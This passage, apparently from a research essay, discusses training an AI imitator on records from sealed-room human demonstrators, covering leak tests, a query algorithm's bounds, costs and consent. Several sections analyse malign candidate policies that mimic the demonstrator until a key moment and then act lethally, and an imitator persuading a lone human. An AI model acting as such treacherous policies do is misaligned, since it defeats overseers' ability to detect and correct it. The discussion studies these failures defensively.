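A demonstrator may hear the name without writing it down, so the supervisor can show them ten surnames after the recorder has closed the file and ask which one sounds familiar. Over 20 days, a demonstrator who was only guessing would be right about twice, and would have about a 1 per cent chance of being right six or more times.

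The test covers only the routes where staff planted something, so finding no leak from the corridor does not show that the demonstrator has no hidden phone. The test is also likely to miss rare leaks. If information from the television reaches the demonstrator on one day in 100, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 test days will show no leak. With 95 per cent confidence, 20 days without a detected leak rule out only leaks that the test would catch on more than about 14 per cent of days.

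To catch AI use, the project needs a question that chatbots answer distinctively. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 participants suspected of using AI named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, and only one of the other participants did. Newer models may give different answers. The question would also miss a demonstrator who consults a chatbot about one hard paragraph but answers the dinner question without it. Such brief use is common. In 40 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the worker had exchanged just one message with ChatGPT.

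Another test checks whether knowing about outside events makes the sealed actions easier to predict. It tests the room itself, whereas the cup-final test in the previous section tests a network's model of the room. Here too, the entry state should contain no clue to the event. For example, someone could toss a coin after the door closes to decide whether a radio in the next room plays football or music all afternoon.

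The project should then choose one feature to compare in advance, such as whether the answer recommends the cheaper option, because a whole day's typing varies so much that a one-bit leak would go unnoticed. Over 250 episodes, about 125 for each result, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A 20-point difference would stand out, but a 5-point one would look like chance. The test also misses a leak that happens only once or affects a feature the project didn't compare.

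Inspecting the equipment before and after an episode can find problems that no statistical test would. The technician who sets up the computer should check the room for radios and record exactly what software is installed. After the episode, somebody else should check that nothing has changed and read the recorder's log for long pastes or text that appeared without keystrokes. When Xu and Malkin had Anthropic's Claude fill in their survey through a browser in February 2026, the text arrived with none of the usual keyboard events. The computer should allow copying and pasting within the room and log it because, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, blocking it removes one of the best signs that someone has used AI.

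An inspection will miss a phone that the demonstrator carries in and out hidden in a sock, and the log will look normal if they read from that phone and retype the text. An inspection also can't detect a conversation with the person who brought lunch. Inspectors can also be wrong about what they have checked. For example, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI evaluations believed to be isolated had been misconfigured.

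The interview after each episode fills some of these gaps. It should work well for accidental leaks, since a demonstrator has no reason to hide that they heard a siren. It will work badly for deliberate AI use, given that about two-thirds of the workers caught using AI in July 2023 denied it.

When any of these checks finds a leak, the project should end the record at the point where the leak began, whether or not the demonstrator mentioned it. If the project removes only the days on which someone wrote about the cheering, it will keep days on which the cheering changed a demonstrator's mind without being mentioned. If three demonstrators were working in rooms on the same street when the cheering began at four o'clock, all three records should stop then.

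## Calling the demonstrator back when the imitator is in use

Even a perfectly sealed room produces records only of a person who is shut in for the day and knows it. Customers will use the imitator in other situations, where its words may take effect immediately and someone may reply. The imitator therefore needs a rule for when to stop and ask the demonstrator to choose. Such a request is called a *query*.

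### Sealed training and open use

Suppose the small town puts the imitator in charge of the reservoir's release valve on a stormy night. An engineer types in the water level every few minutes, and the imitator answers "open" or "wait". No sealed demonstrator did anything like this. Their reports stayed in the room until five, so they could fix a mistake at three o'clock before it affected anyone, and nobody outside replied to anything they wrote.

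Two candidate programs could predict all 250 sealed episodes equally well and still make different predictions about the valve. One might predict that the demonstrator would be as careful with a live valve as with a report, and the other that they would panic. The sealed records don't change the ratio of the two programs' weights. If each has half the weight, and they give "open" probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent, an imitator that averages them opens the valve half the time.

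The imitator's mistakes also change what it sees next. Once it has flooded a road, the engineer's messages will look even less like anything in the records. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, objects to the usual split between training and use because it assumes that the inputs won't shift much between the two. The paper reviews one earlier analysis in which the bound on an imitator's errors grows with the square of the number of steps.

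The project also has to decide whether the imitator should predict what the demonstrator would type at the valve or what they would type in the sealed room, given the same readings. The sealed records are much better evidence about the second, and a sealed query can settle it directly. But the answer may be wrong for the valve, because a person who has only written reports may not think about how fast water rises. Telling demonstrators that someone might act on any answer helps with their attitude but gives them no practice.

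### How the imitator decides to ask

In the 2021 algorithm, the imitator calls the demonstrator back when its best candidates disagree. Each candidate is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. For an imitator that writes text, an action is a word.

The imitator updates the policies' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. If it also used its own actions, it would be treating its guesses as evidence about the demonstrator.

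At each step, it ranks the policies by weight and keeps a *top set*. With *w*ₙ as the weight of the policy in place *n*, and α as a threshold that the developer picks, a policy stays in the set if

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m.$$

The sum covers the policy itself and everything ranked above it. For each action *a*, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and uses whatever probability is left over to query:

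$$i(a) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top set}} \pi(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a i(a).$$

So it takes action *a* by itself with probability *i*(*a*), and with probability θ the demonstrator chooses. Here is the valve again, with four policies and α = 0.02:

| Policy | Weight | Share of running total | "open" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
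| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Policy D falls below the threshold. Among the remaining policies, the lowest probabilities are 0.10 for "open" and 0.40 for "wait", so the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 0.50. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. If α were 0.005, for example, D would stay in, the lowest probability for "wait" would be zero, and the imitator would query with probability 0.90.

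Suppose A is the demonstrator's true policy. The valve then opens with probability 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.15, compared with 0.10 if the demonstrator made every decision. In general, if the true policy is in the top set and gives an action probability *d*(*a*), the minimum can't exceed *d*(*a*), so

$$P(a) = i(a) + \theta\, d(a) \le (1 + \theta)\, d(a).$$

An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero for the imitator too. Over a long answer, the factors 1 + θ multiply, so if the query probabilities along the answer sum to at most 1, the imitator is at most 2.72 times as likely as the demonstrator to give that answer.

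### The exact bounds

The theorems assume that the true policy is on the imitator's list. Write *w* for its starting weight, *k* for the number of possible actions, and

$$s = \frac{k}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The bound on querying, where θₜ is the query probability at step *t*, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s.$$

Because the probabilities are cubed, this allows infinitely many queries as long as they become rare fast enough. If θₜ fell as 1/√*t*, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and never stop making them.

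Let *E* be the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step. Then

$$P(E) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*, which has to be a guess, since nobody knows the true policy. For α < *w*, the imitator's unaided choices converge on the demonstrator's:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_a |i_t(a) - d_t(a)|\Big)^3 \,\Big|\, E\right] \le \frac{s}{1 - \alpha/w}.$$

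Two further bounds require a *fair* setting, in which neither the demonstrator nor the environment reacts to the record of who chose which action. One limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far the imitator's distribution over the first *t* steps is from the demonstrator's. Given *E*, and again with α < *w*,

$$\text{KL}_t(\text{imitator} \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}) \le \frac{s^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\, t^{2/3} - \log\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

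This grows more slowly than *t*, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. The other is the paper's main result. If a bad event *B* within the first *t* steps would have probability *p* with the demonstrator acting throughout, then with the imitator

$$P(B \text{ and } E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

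The bound goes to zero as *p* does, no matter how bad *B* is. The earlier theory the paper reviews, by contrast, assumes a limit on the harm any mistake can do.

The last bound excludes very little in an example with two actions, *w* = 0.1 and α = 0.001. The true policy then stays in the top set with at least 99 per cent probability, but *s* is about 500 billion. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1, and so excludes anything, only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−345,000. By comparison, any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^−301.

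The algorithm does far better than its bounds in the paper's toy simulation. The demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy travellers by deciding four yes-or-no features, such as whether a restaurant has a Michelin star. There are 531,441 possible policies, and α is 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries, or roughly one for every 25 requests, and no client quit. If the policies started with equal weights, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities was about 2 × 10^50.

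The inequality with the factor 1 + θ is therefore more useful in practice than the main theorem, because a project can calculate θ as the imitator runs. The inequality still requires the true policy to be in the top set. If the true policy were the 10^14-bit program that stores the demonstrator's brain, *w* would be 2 to the power −10^14, and α would have to be smaller still. Real candidates will be approximations, which the theorems don't cover. The paper suggests only that if the best approximation makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator plausibly will too.

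### Queries through a closed door

The theorems assume a setting that never resets, and closing the door at nine doesn't reset it. The paper contrasts a learner that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. An imitator in use is like the second learner, because damage such as a flooded town persists.

Sealed episodes do give the algorithm a better start. The paper proposes letting the demonstrator make many choices in a row at first, then using the resulting weights as the starting weights. If half the weight is on policies that confidently predict the wrong word, observing a single word from the demonstrator nearly doubles the true policy's weight. A year in the room would eliminate most policies that are wrong about writing reports, but not those that are wrong only about live valves.

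When the imitator queries the demonstrator, the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is on call, knows the whole history, picks one action and hands back control. A person sealed in the room at two o'clock can't do that without information leaking in from outside. The question would tell them that a town is flooding, and even an empty message would reveal that the imitator was unsure about something.

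The project can hold the query until the next morning and use it as that day's task input. This keeps the room sealed, but the task now depends on outside events, which the closed pool was meant to prevent. The history also includes everything the imitator has typed so far, so the demonstrator begins the day by reading an AI's unfinished work.

When called back, the demonstrator should finish the whole answer, since spending a day on one word would be wasteful. Every word they type can update the imitator's weights. This departs from the algorithm, in which the imitator may take over again after one action, so somebody would have to check that the proofs still hold.

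Fairness is also harder to maintain. If human answers take a day and the imitator's take a second, customers can tell them apart and may trust them differently. To prevent this, the project could deliver every answer the next morning. Demonstrators may also be warier when they know they are finishing an AI's work. They would be less likely to notice that they were doing so if ordinary training tasks sometimes included half-finished answers by other people.

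When a decision about a valve can't wait until the next day, the imitator needs a default that is safe without an answer, such as handing control to the engineer. The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post announcing the paper, also raises the possibility that many careful systems will stop at the same time. If 100 towns use the same imitator, a regional storm could make it hand over 100 valves in one night.

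### How many queries it takes

A commenter under the post sketches a simpler way to count queries. Suppose there are only two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The malign hypotheses have a total starting weight of at most ε. The true hypothesis has a starting weight of at least δ, so the imitator can discard any hypothesis that starts below δ.

At each step, let *p*₀ be the total starting weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and *p*₁ the total for 1. The imitator outputs 0 if *p*₀ exceeds *p*₁ by more than ε, or if none of them predicts 1. It outputs 1 in the opposite case, and otherwise it queries the demonstrator. The malign hypotheses can't reverse a lead of more than ε, so the winning action is the one the other hypotheses would have chosen without them. The sketch assumes that following the other hypotheses is safe, and that querying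 instead of acting never makes things worse. The commenter admits that the second assumption is questionable, as the valve shows.

While the surviving weight is well above ε, the imitator queries only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of what is left. It takes about log₂(1/ε) halvings to get down to ε. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis, and since each has a weight of at least δ, there are about ε/δ left to remove. The total is roughly

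$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With ε = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−20, this is 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 queries. At one query per sealed episode and 250 episodes a year, they would take just over four years. At 20 queries a day, they would take 52 days, but some answers would be wasted because the imitator would send each day's queries before learning from any of that day's answers.

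Real demonstrators aren't deterministic, and a malign hypothesis could go undetected if it changed the probabilities only slightly. Another commenter expects the number of queries in that case to grow as (ε/δ)². The same numbers then give about a million queries, or 4,200 years at one a day. This commenter is evidently Christiano, since Cohen credits him with the original discussion of treacherous models.

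He also sees a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the method hopeless even without the square. He argues that a model of a person might be a trillion bits long, so it wouldn't be surprising if the true model needed 100 bits more than a malign one. There would then be about 2^100 malign models shorter than the true one, since padding the shortest malign model with meaningless bits would alone produce that many.

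Cohen replies, much as he and Hutter do elsewhere, that a malign model has to contain an honest one, which should be shorter on its own. Christiano answers that the honest model can be longer than the malign model containing it, since a program that runs X and then runs whatever X prints can be much shorter than what X prints.

Cohen has a better argument about timing. Even if a malign model has a thousand times the true model's weight, a single query catches it when it deviates. The number of queries becomes large only if many models deviate at different moments. Spreading out their deviations would wear down the demonstrator and help the remaining models, but a model that deviates early gets caught and gains nothing. Cohen therefore expects many of them to deviate at the same few important moments, when one answer from the demonstrator would remove them all.

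Christiano replies that a competent model would avoid moments when other models are likely to trigger a query. If people will answer only a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign models, he expects the damage to be at least as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen points out that the imitator queries whenever a model in the top set deviates, so it doesn't need to predict which moments matter. This protects against deviations as long as somebody answers, but it doesn't limit the number of answers needed. Cohen cares more about the long-run share of steps that need a query than about the total.

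The four years are therefore an illustration and not a forecast. If ε/δ were ten bits larger, they would become more than 4,000 years.

### Asking at random

A project could also send the demonstrator a random share of the tasks, whether or not the imitator is unsure. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proves a bound for an agent that works like this. The agent uses a universal prior, samples its actions from its own predictions, and doesn't count those actions as evidence. At each decision, a coin flip determines whether the agent acts or sees what the demonstrator (in Ortega's terms, the world) would have done. The agent commits to an answer before it knows the result of the flip.

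Let ρ be the probability that the agent acts, and suppose that ρ/(1 − ρ) never exceeds *r*. If *w* is the starting weight of the true model, the total expected divergence over all of the agent's decisions satisfies

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\text{demonstrator} \,\|\, \text{agent})_t\big] \le r \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

This bound doesn't apply to sealed training followed by open use. The imitator acts with probability 0 during training and 1 afterwards, and ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite when ρ is 1. The imitator can also tell from its inputs whether it is in training or in use. The valve is an instance of the problem Ortega explains: if a signal shows whether the agent must act, what it learned from watching need not carry over to its own choices.

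The project can meet the condition by flipping the coin while the imitator is in use. If the demonstrator handles a random tenth of the tasks, *r* is 9. For a true model of 1,000 bits, the imitator's total divergence is at most 9,000 bits, far less than any figure in the 2021 bounds.

But the bound applies to the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, which is the less cautious direction. If the demonstrator would certainly type "wait" and the imitator opens the valve 1 per cent of the time, this divergence is only 0.0145 bits per decision. A total of 9,000 bits would cover about 620,000 such decisions, and the imitator would wrongly open the valve in about 6,200 of them. The 2021 paper uses the divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator, which becomes infinite if the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never would.

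Random checks also do little against a malign hypothesis that predicts accurately until a single important day, since nine times out of ten the imitator will be acting on that day. A project should use random checks to measure how good the imitator is, and still query the demonstrator whenever the candidates' predictions differ.

### A demonstrator alone with the imitator

The longest counterexample under the post is apparently by Koen Holtman, since the commenter cites a paper of Holtman's as his own. In it, a demonstrator works alone with the AI and will smash it with a big hammer if it misbehaves. Every policy on the list except the true one pursues some goal of its own and takes the hammer into account. These policies therefore all behave exactly as the demonstrator would until the demonstrator is distracted, then all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator.

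Holtman supposes 10^10 policies with equal weights and an α of 10^−4. The *n*th policy has 1/*n* of the running total, so the top set stops at the 10,000th. Ties are broken arbitrarily, so the true policy has a one in a million chance of being included. If it isn't, the whole top set agrees on the killing and the imitator doesn't query the demonstrator.

The example is correct but doesn't contradict the theorems. They guarantee that the true policy stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. Here α/*w* is a million, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Cohen replies that a small enough α makes the probability that the true policy never drops out as high as anyone wants. With α = 10^−13, all 10^10 policies are in the set and the guaranteed probability is 99.9 per cent. At the critical moment the true policy gives the killing a probability of zero and the other policies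 give every other action a probability of zero, so the imitator is certain to query. A single answer from the demonstrator then eliminates all the other policies, because they all place the killing at the same moment.

Holtman accepts this for α below one over the number of policies. In his scenario for larger values, the policies disagree after the killing about what to do next, so the imitator queries the dead demonstrator. It records the lack of a response as a decision to do nothing, and gradually concludes that doing nothing was what the demonstrator had always wanted. It would then be a good imitator by the theorem's measure, because the theorem compares the imitator and the demonstrator at each step given everything that has already happened, including the killing.

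A project can prevent the false lesson by recording a missing answer as missing and keeping the imitator stopped until a person replies. This also removes any advantage in deviating at night, when no demonstrator is at work.

In a sealed room, if the query is a fixed file and the imitator isn't running during the episode, the imitator can't watch for a distraction or respond to what the demonstrator does. It can only try to persuade them with text it has already written. But nobody else is there to notice if the text works. In an office, a colleague might glance at the screen and ask why anyone would want the valve open. Alone, the demonstrator could be persuaded over eight hours to open it, and nobody else would know until the episode ended.

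Giving the same query to two demonstrators in separate rooms would help. If the text has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of them, independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading both. The real figure would be higher because both read the same argument. Somebody outside should compare the answers before either takes effect. As with unfinished episodes, both answers should stay in the training data, even if that person rejects one.

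## What isolation costs

A sealed day costs more than the same work done in an office, and sending one query to two demonstrators means paying for two people, two rooms and two supervisors. The answer may also be worse, because the demonstrator can't call anyone, check the web or get away from the question.

### A budget for one million words

A demonstrator who types 500 words an hour for eight hours produces 4,000 words, so a million words takes 250 episodes. One person would need about a working year to complete them, and ten people in ten rooms would need five weeks. At the 3,000 words a day assumed earlier, the same total would take 334 episodes.

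South Korea pays people for similar work when it isolates the writers of its national college entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), until students have sat it. JoongAng Ilbo's *수능 출제위원들 역대 최장 41일 ‘감금생활’… 마지막 시험 시작 후 집으로*, a newspaper report on the 2017 exam, puts their pay at about 300,000 won a day. The nearest equivalent to the supervisor is a teacher who watches over an exam room and earns 170,000 won for the day, according to Segye Ilbo's *감독 안 하는 교육청 간부… 수능 수당 330만원 받았다* (2026).

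| Item | Rate | 250 episodes, million won |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, eight hours | 300,000 won a day | 75.0 |
| Supervisor, eight hours | 170,000 won a day | 42.5 |
| Entry and exit, an extra hour for both | 58,750 won a day | 14.7 |
| Technician, two hours | 42,500 won a day | 10.6 |
| Writing 300 task inputs | 150,000 won each | 45.0 |
| Room, food and equipment | 100,000 won a day | 25.0 |
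| Total | | 212.8 |

Only the two day rates come from the newspapers. The estimate applies the same rates to the extra hours, with the technician paid the same as the supervisor, and the last two costs are guesses. At a rounded exchange rate of 1,400 won to the dollar, the total is about $152,000, or 15 cents a word.

If the same person did the same tasks at home, the project would pay only for the demonstrator and the task inputs, 120 million won in total. Sealing the room adds 77 per cent to that. The percentage is lower for demonstrators who charge more, because a lawyer, for example, needs no more supervision than a student. With a demonstrator who charges $1,000 a day, the total is about $373,000 and sealing adds 32 per cent.

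Sharing staff between rooms would reduce the cost of supervision. In 2026 the agency that runs the Korean exam confined about 280 administrative staff with about 500 writers and reviewers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *College entrance exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation*. At that ratio, the cost of the supervisor would fall from 42.5 million won to 23.8 million.

The demonstrator's wage could be low or high. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) paid volunteers €195 for three eight-hour days in a laboratory room. At that rate, 250 days would cost €16,250. But those volunteers only had to pass the time and fill in questionnaires. JoongAng Ilbo reports that many people turn down the Korean job because of the stress, even though it pays about 10 million won a month.

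A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. At a million words a year, one demonstrator would need about 11 million years to type that much. Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, can use far less text. The 2023 paper *LIMA* describes turning a large pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens. A million words from a sealed room is therefore a reasonable amount for fine-tuning an existing model.

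Queries cost extra. At about 670,000 won per episode, excluding task-writing, the 1,034 queries in the earlier illustration would cost over three times as much as the whole training set.

### Work that can't be done behind a closed door

The budget assumes that the demonstrator can do the task in isolation. Nobody in a sealed room can write today's market report, negotiate with a supplier or find out why a particular pump keeps failing, because these tasks depend on fresh facts, another person's reply or the result of trying something.

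The people running a project will notice when isolation makes a task impossible, but they may not notice when it only changes how someone does the task. An engineer advising the small town on its reservoir would normally ring the pump's manufacturer to ask about its capacity. In the room, the engineer writes down a plausible assumption and continues. The imitator learns to assume things that the real engineer would have checked, and it will do this even when a customer could have answered the question in a minute. A better instruction is to type the question, say who should answer it, and then continue on a stated assumption, so that the record shows what the engineer wanted to know.

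Some feedback can come from inside the room. A programmer can run code and read the error messages, and a mathematician can use a proof checker, because the software is fixed before the room is sealed. Isolation restricts programming less than most professions, unless the program has to connect to a live service. It restricts teaching much more, because a teacher needs pupils, and any pupils in the room would have to be sealed in too.

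Task writers can also prepare answers to requests they expect. A doctor working on an old case could ask for a blood test and receive the result from a file on the computer. This makes a good deal of diagnostic work possible despite the isolation, but the file contains only what its writer thought of. If requests for unusual scans always return "not available", demonstrators will stop making them, and the imitator will learn not to make them either.

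The offline library can supply statutes, standard formulas and other settled facts, but even a very good one doesn't fully replace the web. JoongAng Ilbo reports that the Korean exam writers had thousands of textbooks, reference works and workbooks, yet the agency still let them search the internet for material on their questions while a security guard watched. The 2026 writers also had internet access for this. In a demonstrator's room, each search would be a leak, because the results change from day to day and an AI may have written them.

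The library also brings outside writing into the room, and an AI may have written some of it. A copy of an encyclopaedia from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains little AI text but lacks the last four years of events. In this year's copy, nobody can reliably tell which of the recent paragraphs a person wrote. For contract review, a sensible compromise is to use this year's statutes with textbooks from before 2022. The project will eventually have to update the statutes, or the imitator may confidently cite a repealed law. It should make these updates on dates fixed in advance and record which edition each episode used.

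### Eight hours alone

The most relevant evidence for an episode of one working day is the laboratory study by Stijovic and colleagues. Thirty women aged 18 to 33 each spent three separate days in the same comfortable room. On one day they had meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family. On another they had meals but no calls, and on the third they had calls but no food between breakfast and evening. They had no phone or internet of their own on any day.

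Without the calls, the women reported less energy, by 1.7 points on a scale from 4 to 20, and slightly more fatigue. Both changes were about as large as those on the day without food. They also felt lonelier, by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and more eager to get out of the situation, by 9 points. In a second study, of 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown, those who lived alone or described themselves as very sociable also reported less energy after a day without social contact.

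These effects are modest, and the women were reading or amusing themselves, not writing reports. Working on a hard question might make the day pass faster or make it more tiring. Still, the demonstrator will probably be somewhat low in energy by late afternoon.

An accurate imitator will write the same flat paragraphs. It doesn't get tired, but it learns what a tired person types after seven hours, and a counter in its input shows how much time has passed. If the demonstrator rechecks nine calculations out of ten in the morning but only seven out of ten in the afternoon, the imitator will also skip three out of ten in the afternoon. Deleting the afternoons from the data would leave the imitator with no examples of finishing a report. A better approach is to start a new episode with the finished draft as the task input, so that the imitator does the final check as the demonstrator would at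 nine in the morning.

### Weeks, months and a year

Most of the evidence on longer isolation comes from simulated Mars missions. For its Mars-500 project, the Institute for Biomedical Problems in Moscow shut six healthy men in a 550-cubic-metre mock spacecraft for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. All six finished, but Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* that only two showed neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress.

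The other four each reacted differently. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks. Another developed insomnia, slept about six and a half hours a night and made 64 per cent of the crew's lapses on a weekly attention test. A third drifted onto a 25-hour day, and a fourth slept in two shifts. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other, and rated their workload about a quarter lower after the first few months.

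The crew's reports may understate the problem. The man with depressive symptoms had also scored lowest, before the mission, on a test of how much people try to make a good impression. Three of the others ticked no items on the depression questionnaire in 74 weeks. He may have been the only unhappy man on board, but he may also just have been more candid than the rest. A sealed-room project that relies on a demonstrator saying "I'm fine" at the end of each day may miss distress for the same reason.

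On average, stable differences between the men explained 55 per cent of the variation in their answers. The reactions also appeared fairly early, so Basner and colleagues suggest that much shorter trials could identify vulnerable people. A project planning long episodes could use such trials to screen demonstrators, but its AI would then learn to imitate only people who cope well with isolation.

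Shorter missions seem easier on crews. Six people in a 105-day pilot for Mars-500 showed no change in reported stress, stress hormones or sleep patterns, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. But *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* describes anecdotal reports of poor sleep, low mood and falling motivation among crews wintering in Antarctica. Cognitive performance seems to hold up better than mood. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* cites several long missions in which the group's average performance did not change, although some individuals did worse, including people who were depressed, stressed or short of sleep.

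NASA has since run two 378-day missions, called CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog), at its Johnson Space Center in Houston. Each had a crew of four living in a 158-square-metre habitat. The first mission ended on 6 July 2024, and the second began on 19 October 2025. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* reports that all four members of the second crew came out on 31 October 2026. NASA was still collecting data from them then, so the evidence on how they coped is mainly positive remarks from a welcoming ceremony.

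CHAPEA 2 isolated its crew only physically. According to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026), messages took up to 22 minutes each way, but the crew could follow the news, and the flight engineer, James Spicer, received more than 4,000 emails. That is about eleven a day. The crew came closest to a sealed room during a simulated two-week blackout. NASA's 45-day missions also allow outside contact, including a private weekly conference with family, as *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* describes.

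None of these missions shows what a year without any news does to people, and the crew members always had company. Ellen Ellis, the second crew's medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. A lone demonstrator would have no teammates. Spicer's experience is more encouraging, since he was surprised by how little he missed constant news and found it easier to focus on the mission.

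A year-long episode would also cost more than 250 separate days. Paying one demonstrator 300,000 won a day for 378 days comes to 113 million won, and three shifts of supervisors add 193 million. The total is 2.6 times the cost of the same two jobs in the budget above, for roughly the same million words if the demonstrator takes weekends off. By the last months, the demonstrator might be sleeping badly and doing only the minimum. A few weeks seems the longest episode worth trying, and only with a group.

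### Examination setters and juries

Korea has years of experience isolating exam setters, who work in a group for a few weeks. In 2017 it put more than 700 people in a hotel for 41 days, behind a fence and a sign saying building work was under way. Staff fixed the window screens so nobody could throw out a note. By 2022 nobody could order food in, and guards inspected the food waste, according to Hankyung's *[수능] 출제위원 39일만에 밖으로…합숙기간 3일 더 늘어나*. These rules mainly stop the questions from getting out, so a demonstrator's room could do without the food-waste checks.

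These precautions did not stop a professor from using a passage they already remembered. In August 2022 the professor reviewed an unpublished textbook containing a passage called "Too Much Information", then joined that autumn's setters and used the passage for question 23 of the English exam. *BAI investigation exposes deep-rooted CSAT 'private education cartels'* describes how a well-known lecturer at a private school had obtained the same passage through a teacher and put it in a mock exam in September. Asia Business Daily reports that Korea's state auditor later criticised the exam agency's checks as inadequate. Comparing the finished exam with earlier material might have caught the passage.

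Setters also can't try out their questions on students. For the exam held in November 2025, they replaced 19 of the 45 English questions while in isolation, compared with four in mathematics. The education ministry concluded that these replacements had disrupted the checks on difficulty, and that reviewers' comments weren't fully acted on because time was short. The setters had a month and colleagues to consult, but they still misjudged how hard students would find the English questions. Only 3.11 per cent of candidates got the top grade in English, a record low, and the head of the agency resigned, according to Segye Ilbo's *45문항 중 19문항 교체”… 1등급 비율 역대 최저, ‘불영어’ 원인 나왔다*.

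Courts sequester juries to keep outside information from them, which is closer to what a demonstrator needs. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial lived in a hotel for about nine months in 1995, and the judge replaced ten jurors with alternates during that time. A project to imitate one particular person could not replace a demonstrator who had to leave.

A court also has an easier job, because it only has to keep jurors from hearing about one subject. They can watch a film or see their family as long as nobody mentions the trial. A sealed-room project can't rely on a list of forbidden subjects, because a conversation about almost anything might affect what the demonstrator writes next.

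### Consent and the right to leave

The Korean rules would be a poor model for demonstrators' rights. Setters could leave only in an emergency, such as a death in the immediate family, and then only for a limited time with a police or security escort. Leaking a question is punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The Mars-500 crew, by contrast, signed consent forms, received pay and could quit at any time. In Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026), Ellis described her year as "living in captivity of our own free will", and a project has to protect that free will for its demonstrators.

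Letting the demonstrator leave freely also lets the imitator learn when the demonstrator would refuse. In a long episode, a large bonus for finishing would interfere with this almost as much as a locked door. Pay should build up daily, so that someone who leaves on day 20 gets 20 days' pay.

Some participants will leave early. In an earlier Moscow study, one participant quit on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. *Retinal vascular changes and arterial stiffness during 8-month isolation and confinement* reports that one of the six crew members in SIRIUS-21, an eight-month mission also held in Moscow, withdrew after 33 days because of a health problem that followed a minor arm injury. That was the only departure among the 20 people who started Mars-500, SIRIUS-21 and the two CHAPEA missions, but the organisers had selected them all carefully. Ordinary professionals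 would probably leave more often.

The project can treat a medical exit like the fire alarm. If a demonstrator faints at two o'clock, the record should end where they began to feel ill. A headache that lasts all day is harder to deal with, since the person keeps working but writes less well. It seems best to keep that day and note the headache in the project's own files, because people work with headaches.

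Isolation also delays news from home. If a demonstrator's father goes into hospital at noon, telling the demonstrator breaks the seal, but waiting until five o'clock would be cruel. Demonstrators should decide before they go in which news they want to hear immediately, so that nobody has to weigh a family emergency against a day's data. If such news arrives, the supervisor ends the episode and tells them.

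Consent has to cover the later use of the imitator as well as the day in the room. Researchers can hide who took part in a study by replacing names with letters, as Basner and colleagues did, but an imitator reproduces a person's way of writing and arguing, which colleagues may recognise. The demonstrator needs to know who will use the imitator, for what and for how long, and what happens if they change their mind. Deleting a file before training removes it completely, but after training its influence is in the model's parameters, and the only sure remedy is to train again without it. Researchers who can't afford to retrain should tell the demonstrator before asking for consent.

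### Cheaper partial measures

Many projects that might consider a sealed room mainly want to keep AI text out of their data, and they can get much of that benefit for less.

| Measure | What it mostly keeps out | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised offline workstations | AI use during the work | Protection from news, conversation and well-hidden devices |
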